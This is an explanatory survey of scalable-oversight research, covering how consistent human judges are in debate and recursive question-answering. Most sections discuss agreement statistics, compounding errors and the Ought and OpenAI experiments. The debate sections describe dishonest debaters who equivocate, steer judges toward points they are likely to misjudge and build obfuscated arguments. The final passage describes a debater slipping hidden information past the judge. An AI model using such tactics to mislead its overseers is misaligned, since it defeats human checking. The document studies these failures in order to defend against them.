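# Consistency of human judgement in debate and recursive question-answering oversight

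## What do human overseers do in these protocols, and what counts as consistent?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems on work they cannot do or check unaided. Developers often train a system on human judgements. A person reads an answer and says whether it is good, and the system learns to produce more answers like the ones judged good. This stops working when the answer is a thousand-page proof or a transport plan for a whole city, because nobody can tell whether it is good by reading it.

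Two families of proposals from the late 2010s try to make hard questions manageable by giving people smaller things to judge. In recursive question-answering, an overseer (a person whose answers or verdicts are used to train or check an AI system) splits a hard question into easier ones, and people split those in turn, until one person can settle each piece. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and an overseer called the judge reads the argument and decides between them. The original proposals for both schemes mostly refer to "the human", in the singular. Any real project would need many people working on many days, and it would matter whether they interpreted the questions the same way.

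### Splitting, answering and combining

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first written in January 2016, presents the recursive idea in its purest form. A person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. HCH is a recursive acronym for the post's title. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, no copy ever does any work. A commenter called Vaniver described a strategy that does end, in which Hugh answers what he can alone, splits questions that are too complicated, and builds his own answer from the replies.

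A holiday question adapted from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows the work involved. Hugh leaves in three weeks and wants to know whether to go to Alaska or Bali. He splits this into smaller questions about which place is warmer, which is cheaper, and whether he can get a passport in time for Bali. The copy of Hugh who receives the passport question asks in turn how long the expedited service takes, which is a leaf question, meaning one that a person answers directly. Someone looks it up and replies "two weeks". The copy compares that with the three weeks available and answers yes. Hugh now knows that Bali is warmer, more expensive and reachable, but he still has to decide how much the warmth is worth to him.

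Humans in these protocols split questions, answer leaf questions (those not split further), and combine the answers. Most of the value judgements are made when combining. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) discuss the choice between two designs for a public transit system, where the person answering the top-level question must weigh costs against benefits and decide which risks are acceptable. Nobody has an external measure of a good answer to that question, so a good answer can only be defined by how the human combines the sub-answers.

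Iterated amplification approximates HCH by training. A human expert puts sub-questions to several copies of the current AI system and uses their replies to write a final answer, which the system then learns to predict. At the start the system's replies are random, so the human can only answer questions that are easy enough to answer alone. Once the system has learned to answer those, the human can use its help on slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. To save human time, a second model is trained on records of the human's decisions and takes over most of the work of splitting questions and combining answers. This model will learn whatever standard the human applied, or some mixture of standards if several humans applied different ones.

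No human took part in the experiments. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm to decompose five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The algorithm followed the same rule on every call, so human inconsistency could not arise, and the researchers say explicitly that the results do not show whether people can decompose real tasks. Training required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per problem, and the researchers expected realistic tasks to need many more, which would take a workforce to handle.

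### Judging a debate

In the debate proposal, two AI systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing".

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, answer the holiday question. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes warm weather and leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice has no further argument that would change the judge's mind, she resigns. The debate never covers price or beaches, because strong players follow only the most contested line of argument, which stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments. The proposal rests on the claim that it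 is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The judge's fourth task is therefore to read an exchange whose direction the debaters chose and say who won. Irving and colleagues compare this with the checking step in amplification, where a person sees a question, its sub-questions and their answers, and reconstructs the overall answer. Debate can be much shallower than amplification. If the judge can rank pairs of destinations, a two-step debate is enough to find the best of any number of them, whereas an amplification tree has to grow deeper as the list gets longer.

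Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who is randomly assigned to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where one person faces one unreliable expert with no opponent to point out omissions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) says consultancy is likely a weak baseline because of that even split. However, consultancy does resemble everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

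The theory behind these schemes treats the human judge as very consistent. For their main theoretical result, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm that takes a statement and returns one bit, true or false. With a suitable algorithm as judge, optimal debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes questions far too large for the judge to work through directly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each query. In practice, each of the judge's queries means asking a human rater. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues state that current protocols assume a single human can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. They expect experts to keep disagreeing on some subtasks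 of hard research questions.

### Four ways to be inconsistent

A judge may disagree with himself, for example by awarding the holiday debate to Bob on Monday and then, given the same transcript on Friday, awarding it to Alice. Researchers check for this by showing people the same item twice. For *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators labelled the same texts before and after the main job, and the researchers calculated each person's agreement with himself separately from the agreement between people. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents, and the same stock phrases came up weeks or months apart. Matching decisions on those phrases show that this annotator applied the scheme consistently, but not that a second person would have applied it the same way.

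Different people may also disagree about an item even when each is quite sure of their answer. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) concerns a task in which people say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. Annotators could tick several labels if they were in doubt. They ticked only one in 83% of responses, yet the labels still varied, even on items where an earlier set of annotators had been unanimous. Much of the variation was between individuals, so a project that only asks each overseer "are you sure?" would miss it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists ambiguity in the item, uncertainty in the annotator, genuine disagreement, and the existence of several correct answers as causes of variation. Better instructions might fix ambiguity, but they can't do much when a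 question has more than one correct answer.

The person who asks a question and the person who answers it can also understand it differently. Hugh's copy asks how long an expedited passport takes, meaning the time until he receives it. The answerer replies "two weeks", meaning processing time. Delivery adds eight days, and Hugh misses his flight by one day. Both people were competent, and the answer was true as the answerer understood the question. Using copies of a single person helps less than one might hope, because the copy who answers sees only the sub-question and may know nothing of the trip. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down the chain of earlier questions with each new one, which would help, though it would give everyone more to read.

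In debate, too, the judge may understand the question differently from the person who wrote it, and a debater can exploit a double meaning on purpose. Michael and colleagues reviewed the human debates that their judges got wrong and found that the judge had misread or misinterpreted the question in 17% of them. In their experiment, the question writer's intent was the fixed standard for identifying a misreading. They note that a deployed system answering users would lack that standard, because what an ambiguous question means would depend on the user's situation and reasons for asking.

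Finally, one person's answers to logically related questions may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Alaska to Hawaii, and Hawaii to Bali. He may give these same verdicts every time, and a colleague may agree with all three. The two-step debate about the best destination still fails, because whichever place Alice names, Bob can name one the judge prefers, so the second speaker always wins.

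Debate relies on this kind of coherence to catch lies. In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a very large limit. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob says which. They keep halving until a single number remains for the judge to test. The method works because the parts must add up to the whole, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check one number. Human estimates, such as those of the risk in a plan and in each of its stages, need not add up, so an honest debater could be blamed for a contradiction that the overseers introduced.

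### Agreement, correctness and confidence

None of this shows whether the overseers are right. Reliability is how far repeated judgements of the same item agree, whether from several judges or from one judge over time. Validity is how far the judgements match what they are supposed to measure, such as the true answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case in which researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their raters to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

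Judges make both random and systematic errors. Random error varies from judge to judge or day to day, for example because a judge skips a line or is tired. It shrinks when a project combines independent judgements. Systematic error pushes most judges the same way on the same kind of question, so combining their judgements does not remove it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If the judges all share the belief, they will make the same error and agree with one another.

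The simplest measure of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that two judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each judge picks each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges read the same 100 debates:

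| | Judge 2 picks A | Judge 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 picks A | 50 | 10 |
| Judge 1 picks B | 10 | 30 |

Suppose two judges agree on 80 of 100 debates, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.80. Each picks A 60% of the time and B 40%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the judges had both picked A in 75 debates and both picked B in 5, with the same 20 splits, agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would fall to about 0.22. Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy. If one answer is right in each debate, the table above is compatible with an average accuracy anywhere from 10% (both judges wrong in all 80 debates where they agree) to 90% (both right in all 80).

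Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of judges and with missing ratings. Kraus and Kroll recommend it when not every rater sees every item, which is normal in a large oversight project.

Measured agreement can be modest even among specialists using the same rubric. In *RECITE* (2026), ten domain experts used a fixed rubric to judge, on a scale from 0 to 4, whether eligibility criteria were equivalent. Their agreement ranged from 0.53 to 0.82 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A single agreement figure can also combine different kinds of inconsistency. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all the annotators labelled within the same minute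 and 0.33 lower for tweets whose labels came more than a day apart. The long gaps were concentrated in the later batches, when the annotators were under academic pressure, so it is unclear whether agreement fell because their judgement drifted from day to day or because they were rushed or tired.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Rater calibration gets judges to apply the same standard by having them score the same items and compare results. The practice rounds with feedback that Kraus and Kroll recommend before the main task serve this purpose. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure a judge says he is and how often he is right. If a judge is well calibrated in this sense, about 80% of the verdicts he gives at 80% confidence are correct. Judges who all apply the same standard can still all be overconfident. Michael and colleagues found their judges overconfident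 at the top of the scale in every setting they tested. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

The Brier score measures how close a judge's stated probabilities are to the outcomes. It is the average, over all items, of the squared difference between the probability the judge gave to an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A judge who always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who says 50% every time. If the first judge had given the same verdicts with 70% confidence, the score would have been 0.21.

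## Why does inconsistency matter more when questions are split into sub-questions?

When someone misjudges a finished answer, the mistake affects one rating. In recursive question-answering, a wrong answer to a sub-question goes to the person one level up, who builds on it without having seen how it was produced and then passes the result up. An error rate that would do little harm in ordinary rating can therefore make most of the top-level answers wrong.

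### Fifteen steps that must all be right

Suppose Hugh splits his holiday question in two, the two people who receive the halves split them again, and the next four do the same, which leaves eight leaf questions. Counting Hugh, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people with one step each. Assume that every step has to be right, that errors are independent, and that nobody checks anything. If each step is right with probability p, the final answer is right with probability p¹⁵:

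| Accuracy per step | Final answer right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

For the final answer to be right 90% of the time, each person would have to be right 99.3% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose half the questions go to a strong team that gets 99% of steps right, and half to a weaker team that gets 91% right. Average accuracy per step is still 95%, but 55% of the final answers are right instead of 46%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer trees. However, repeating a step and taking the majority answer does least to remove errors that a whole team shares.

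Some steps may not affect the final answer. If the passport can't arrive in time, a wrong price for Bali does no harm. If only five of the fifteen steps matter, 95% accuracy per step gives a right answer 77% of the time. If all fifteen matter but reviewers catch and fix half of all errors, accuracy per step rises to 97.5% and the final answer is right 68% of the time. But a person who receives only the answer "two weeks" has little to check it against.

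The non-profit Ought tested these schemes with human participants. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* lists ways to organise many workers who have fifteen minutes each, and warns that more calls to workers make a failure somewhere more likely. A mistake at the top always ruins the answer, and a mistake in the middle can ruin it if the people who use that result aren't careful. One suggested remedy is to keep every sub-question open after it has been answered, so that later workers can make small improvements. Whenever an answer changes, the system flags everything that depends on it for review.

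### Right answers to the wrong question

When a question is split, the final answer can be wrong even if everyone answers their part reasonably. Hugh plans to travel with his daughter and asks whether a week in Alaska or Bali is cheaper, but he doesn't mention her. Ann splits the question, asking Ben what a week in Bali costs and Carla what a week in Alaska costs. Ben assumes one traveller. He finds a flight for $1,200 and a room for $700, and answers $1,900. Carla assumes two people sharing a room. She finds two flights at $500 each and a room for $1,300, and answers $2,300. Ann compares the totals and tells Hugh that Bali is cheaper. For Hugh and his daughter, Bali would cost $3,100, or $800 more than Alaska.

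Ben and Carla each answered the question correctly as they understood it, and Ann compared their figures correctly. A reviewer who checked each step separately would approve all three.

If Carla had also assumed one traveller, she would have answered $1,800, and Ann would have told Hugh that Alaska was cheaper. He would have got the right ranking even though both figures were wrong, because Ben and Carla would have misread the question in the same way. The ranking would not have helped him if he had asked whether Bali was within a budget of $2,500.

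Ought considered a version of Vaniver's idea of showing workers the earlier questions. It also considered letting workers send a follow-up question to whoever had asked theirs, which would use up part of a fifteen-minute slot. Under Ought's plan, even a single step might involve more than one person, because one worker might ask a sub-question and another take over when the reply arrived. The second worker would have only the first one's notes, which Ought hoped would bring both to a roughly comparable state of mind.

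### Debate follows one path

A debate follows a single line of argument, so the judge would rule on one point instead of fifteen, and his errors wouldn't add up across the tree. If he is right 95% of the time on such points, he is right about 95% of the time overall. However, the debaters influence which point he rules on, and a dishonest debater may steer towards one the judge is likely to get wrong, so his accuracy on the points they pick matters more than his average accuracy.

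In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove how little a judge needs to inspect to decide a yes-or-no question about an n-bit input. The question's debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the debate transcript combined, that a judge must inspect to be certain of the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well.

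The main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output he claims doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads log₂(s) bits to identify that gate and three more bits for Alice's values for its output and two inputs. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her gate outputs doesn't follow from its inputs, and Bob can name that gate. If her work is honest, any gate he names will pass the judge's check. The judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits in total, or about 23 for a circuit of a million gates. Most of those bits identify the gate, and the judge checks only that one gate.

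Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can settle problems in the class PSPACE. The main theorem covers PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that also allows a help sheet of limited length for each input size. For every problem in this class, the number of bits the judge inspects grows only with the logarithm of the input length n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20 for an input of a million bits. The number can't go much lower, because if the answer depends on every bit of the input, even a judge who picks his queries at random and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂(n) − 3 of them.

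If people checked all million gates in a tree, they could make only about one error in ten million steps to get the final answer right 90% of the time. Debate removes that requirement, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never misreads a bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list weaker debaters and queries about human values among their open problems.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also aim to use few human judgements and model the human as an oracle, so neither allows for judges who read a question differently.

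### Ought's experiments with people

Ought first had people break down tasks. By late 2019, it had them break down the evaluation of an expert's work instead, with more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week in total. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a true claim from a false one.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with sub-claims, and the sub-claims with short quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw a single step and estimated how likely the claim was, given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered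 49 trees, 24 of them for true claims, with about four steps per tree and seven or eight judgements per step.

Judges who saw only the claim performed at chance. With the full trees and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Each tree had four steps, so the method would be expected to accept about 10 of 24 true claims if each step of a sound argument passed about 81% of the time.

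Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and they are rather strange. A step passed if roughly its least convinced judge gave it a probability above 23%. When Ought instead used the median judge and a cutoff of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. The results were this sensitive to the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average judgement was above 50% even when the claim was false, so averaging the judges would have let more false claims through.

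Missing context caused some of the errors. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. Other parts of the review made this clear, for instance by mentioning that one of them had finished college, but the opposing expert couldn't fit the evidence into a short quotation.

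Other steps were too hard for judges even when they could see the evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics was what excited him, and the judges missed the gap. Under a more lenient setting that Ought used to study mistakes, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked missing evidence.

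Ought concluded that the task was not clear enough to participants and suggested better instructions, more practice with feedback, and perhaps starting with arguments about arithmetic. The experiment had other weaknesses. The same Ought employee wrote both the claim and the argument for it, the instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and some judges saw several steps of one tree. Ought also couldn't show that two levels of argument worked better than one, which matters because the scheme depends on deeper trees handling harder questions.

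Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and longer texts. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results on the forum LessWrong, where a reader later asked what had happened to the work and what that implied for similar schemes. Ought went on to break down tasks for language models instead of people, and published a library and tutorial for doing so.

### Summarising a book from its summaries

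Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried the recursive approach on a larger task in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Versions of GPT-3 summarised a novel passage by passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. A fixed algorithm did the splitting, which typically produced about 200 passages per book and about 20 summaries one level up. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, and the model learned from both.

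OpenAI trained its labellers with fairly extensive materials. A second labeller often gave detailed feedback on the first labeller's work, and the first could respond. In its written guidelines, OpenAI asked for coverage of the important points, accuracy, and coherence. It also asked for abstraction, meaning larger themes instead of lists of events, mainly at the higher levels, but let each labeller decide how much abstraction should count. When summaries differed in length, labellers had to say which made better use of its length.

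Labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised. At the upper levels that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary that repeated an error in them could still earn a good rating. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original book, which might have stopped errors from accumulating. They decided against it because the models could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) and because it would have complicated the work.

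For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on the relative quality of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues largely reused the procedures of an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Labellers in that project agreed 73% of the time when comparing pairs of short summaries, where guessing would give 50%. Their agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeller and the difficulty of the comparison.

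The best model's book summaries were on average much worse than human-written ones, though just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any individual step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors building up from level to level.

Labellers agreed with each other less often when they found the input summaries less coherent. Poor work at the bottom of the tree made the people above less consistent, whereas in the fifteen-step calculation a mistake at the bottom had no effect on the accuracy of the people above. Wu and colleagues suggest this loss of consistency as one reason why training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first part of it.

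They also found that the model lost context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. As a partial remedy, the guidelines called for marking uncertainty with a word such as "maybe" in square brackets, so that the doubt would be visible at the next level up. Later models can read an entire novel at once, so this task no longer needs splitting.

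### The dispute over splitting problems

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth attacked the whole approach in a post he described as deliberately one-sided, calling HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, but the bureaucracies still work badly because coordination is hard.

Wentworth also pointed to an earlier Ought experiment, in which people took turns of a few minutes at a programming puzzle and left notes in a shared document. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. He added that a lawyer and a business owner who work together usually produce a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, despite centuries of commercial incentive to close that gap. He granted that some problems, such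 as production lines, split well, but thought that aligning AI this way would require splitting almost every problem, so a single one that could not be split well could ruin the result.

The researcher Wei Dai replied that economists mostly explain the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, and that copies of one person would have no such conflicts. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people still had plenty of trouble coordinating, even though hardly anyone in them was playing politics. Another commenter supported him by describing a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed on a price for each unit of infection risk. Their difficulty had been finding out what each activity was worth to the others.

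Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that copies of one AI system could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and then all use it, whereas a human organisation has to teach every member. Wentworth accepted this, but said that testing such methods on people should then be a high priority. Before the puzzle experiment, Shah had also predicted that ten-minute turns would be too short for a hard problem, and said he would have been more hopeful about thirty-minute turns. Others pointed out that companies regularly do things no individual could, despite the overhead. An engineer replied from experience that a team of ten manages this by constantly explaining things to each other, and that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail.

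The reply about copies is the most useful of these for consistency. Copies of one person or model would tend to fill a gap in a question in the same way, whereas different people would not. But no copy of Ben would have known about Hugh's daughter either.

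## Can debaters win by using one phrase in two senses?

Ben and Carla misread Hugh's question by accident. A debater defending a wrong answer has a reason to cause such misreadings. She can make a claim with two possible meanings and rely on whichever suits her at the time. This is called equivocation. A team at OpenAI encountered it in the second half of 2019, when it tested debate with people standing in for the AI systems, and designed a rule called cross-examination to prevent it.

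### Physics debates between people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the project as a search for ways to get correct answers from experts when nobody present can check those answers. If a layperson hires a physicist and pays by how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to get them right. A method that solved this problem for human experts might also work for training AI systems.

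In each debate, two people who understood a physics question argued for different answers, one right and one clearly worse. A judge who found the question confusing chose between the answers. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. It first planned to compare judges' accuracy with a baseline, but decided that honesty should have an obvious advantage, which would also be quicker to check.

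At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of whatever they liked, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts, but the workers rushed. The team then brought in very capable and motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The results were still unreliable.

A dishonest debater could avoid the weak parts of her argument. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked an unrelated question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections each side had answered. A dishonest debater could also set up the problem in a misleading way and then make only true statements about it.

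The team responded by narrowing each debate to a single point. In every round, each debater writes an argument of two to four claims, totalling at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this continues until the debate reaches a depth limit or nobody challenges an objection. The judge decides the whole debate based on the final round. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

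Judges now had only a small claim to rule on, as the theory of debate requires. But the claim had lost most of its context, and the debaters had very little space to explain what it meant.

### True in one sense, useful in another

Suppose Alice tries to prove Y by arguing that X is true and that X implies Y, but X is true only in one sense and implies Y only in another. If Bob attacks the claim that X is true, Alice says she meant it in the first sense. If he attacks the step from X to Y, she says she meant it in the second. The debate follows only one of these lines, so the judge sees only one of her defences, and each is sound on its own.

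Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She supports this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, she can add the two counts, but the second should be one, because only 7 lies in that range. The halving method that Irving and colleagues used to catch a false count of primes therefore works only if both debaters agree where each range ends.

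In the floating-ice example from the physics debates, an iceberg with an air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. Displacement is the volume of water a floating object pushes aside. Suppose the iceberg weighs 100 kilograms and pushes aside 100 litres of water, with 90 litres of ice and 10 litres of trapped air below the waterline. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice still weighs 100 kilograms, so it still has to push aside 100 litres. It sinks until 100 litres of ice are below the waterline.

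| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 90 to 100 litres | Not necessarily |
| The ice and the trapped air | No, it stays at 100 litres | Yes |

The argument works only if one meaning has a "yes" in both columns, and neither does. Barnes and colleagues found more ways to read the phrase. For example, "displacement" could refer to displaced air as well as water, and "weight" has two definitions that differ slightly because the surrounding air also buoys the iceberg up.

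The judge can't rule against anyone who says something ambiguous, because the honest debater will also say ambiguous things. Neither side can define every term in 250 characters, especially when the concepts are new to the judge. Bob could point out that Alice used total displacement to argue that water spills but is now defending only the displacement of the ice. The team found this unreliable because it takes up much of Bob's space and the judge has to compare two rounds of the debate. Bob could also ask Alice which meaning she intends. That is enough if there are only two meanings, but her reply may also be ambiguous, and the judge can read only so many clarifications.

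### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice saved just after she made a claim. This is practical for AI systems because a developer can save a copy of a model at any point. Bob can later send the copy a question of up to 200 characters, and it replies in up to 200. The copy doesn't know how the debate went after the claim, so it can't choose the meaning that best answers Bob's attack. Bob can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and pick which answer to show the judge. That exchange replaces one of his arguments, and the judge spends no time on the rest of the questioning.

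In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and air together. If the copies usually say the ice alone, Bob quotes one of them and attacks the conclusion, because having more ice below the waterline doesn't mean the iceberg pushes aside more water in total. If they usually say both, he attacks the premise, because the air escapes and doesn't sink lower. If Alice gives inconsistent answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. If the copies refuse to choose, he rephrases the question and eventually quotes the refusals as evidence of evasion.

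In the primes debate, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in mathematical symbols. The answer is "greater than 5 and at most 10", so the range contains only one prime and the claim that there are two is false.

The rule doesn't help when Alice's claims are each clear and true but misleading together. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a separate fix that adds a question to every round about which answer is better given everything said in that round. The honest debater can make that question the topic of the next round.

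The evidence that cross-examination works is informal. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it seemed to help in several practical examples, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. Letting Bob choose among ten answers could harm an honest debater who is slightly inconsistent. If honest copies give an odd answer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one odd answer in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The judge would need to know how many times Bob had asked to decide how much one odd answer mattered.

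Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" more narrowly, for the step in which Bob names a wrong gate in Alice's circuit but doesn't question a copy of her.

### What the theory gains and assumes

Without cross-examination, debate can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. For a problem in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked step by step but may be exponentially long. For a 100-bit input, the proof could have 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰.

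Ordinary debate has difficulty with computations that use more memory than the judge could read. Alice can only loosely describe the memory at the start, middle and end of such a computation. Her description of the middle might fit many exact states that follow from the start and many others that lead to the end, even if no single state does both. Whichever half Bob attacks, she can say she meant a state that fits that half, just as she could change what "between" meant. With cross-examination, Bob can ask the saved copies for any single bit of any state. He can show the judge any contradiction in their answers. If the answers are consistent, they describe a single computation with a wrong step, and Bob can narrow the debate to that step.

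The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and know everything the other knows, so Bob can predict how Alice's copies will answer. A commenter on the write-up doubted the assumption about shared knowledge, because two copies of one person racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and know little about the other's. Someone replied that both debaters could run on the same model and also share its internal state.

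The team also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies that both sides would stick to. A debater has to coordinate with her other copies while being unpredictable to an opponent who is also a copy of her. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another and teammates must make the same move but cannot secretly agree on it.

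The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. Later experiments showed that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a few wrong steps without knowing where they are. The honest debater doesn't know either, and cross-examination doesn't help, because nobody is changing the meaning of anything. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution. They concluded that debate between debaters with limited computing power can essentially be trusted only for conclusions the debaters have the resources to verify.

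Barnes and Christiano also found that honest arguments could require extremely precise judgements. They wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. At the lowest level they reached, the two sides' largest disagreement was over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Two judges whose confidence differed by only a few percentage points could easily give opposite verdicts.

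Some of the theory allows for inconsistent human answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* in which the same question can receive a different answer each time someone asks it. One debater, Alice, states the probability of a "yes". If the other debater, Bob, disputes her figure, the judge collects many independent answers and checks whether the share of yeses is close enough to her figure.

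The formula would call for about 20 million human answers to one disputed question, even if a shift of one percentage point in those answers could change the probability of the final result by at most one point. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than a practical system would need. But even a huge number of answers wouldn't help if half the people read the question one way and half read it another, because the share of yeses would average the answers to two different questions.

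Holland and colleagues prove that Alice can use the tolerance in this check to convey information about an unrelated matter, by shifting her figures slightly while keeping them accurate enough to win. The amount she can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge can therefore reach the right verdict and still learn things that Alice selected for her own ends. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose also checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which means more work for the judge.

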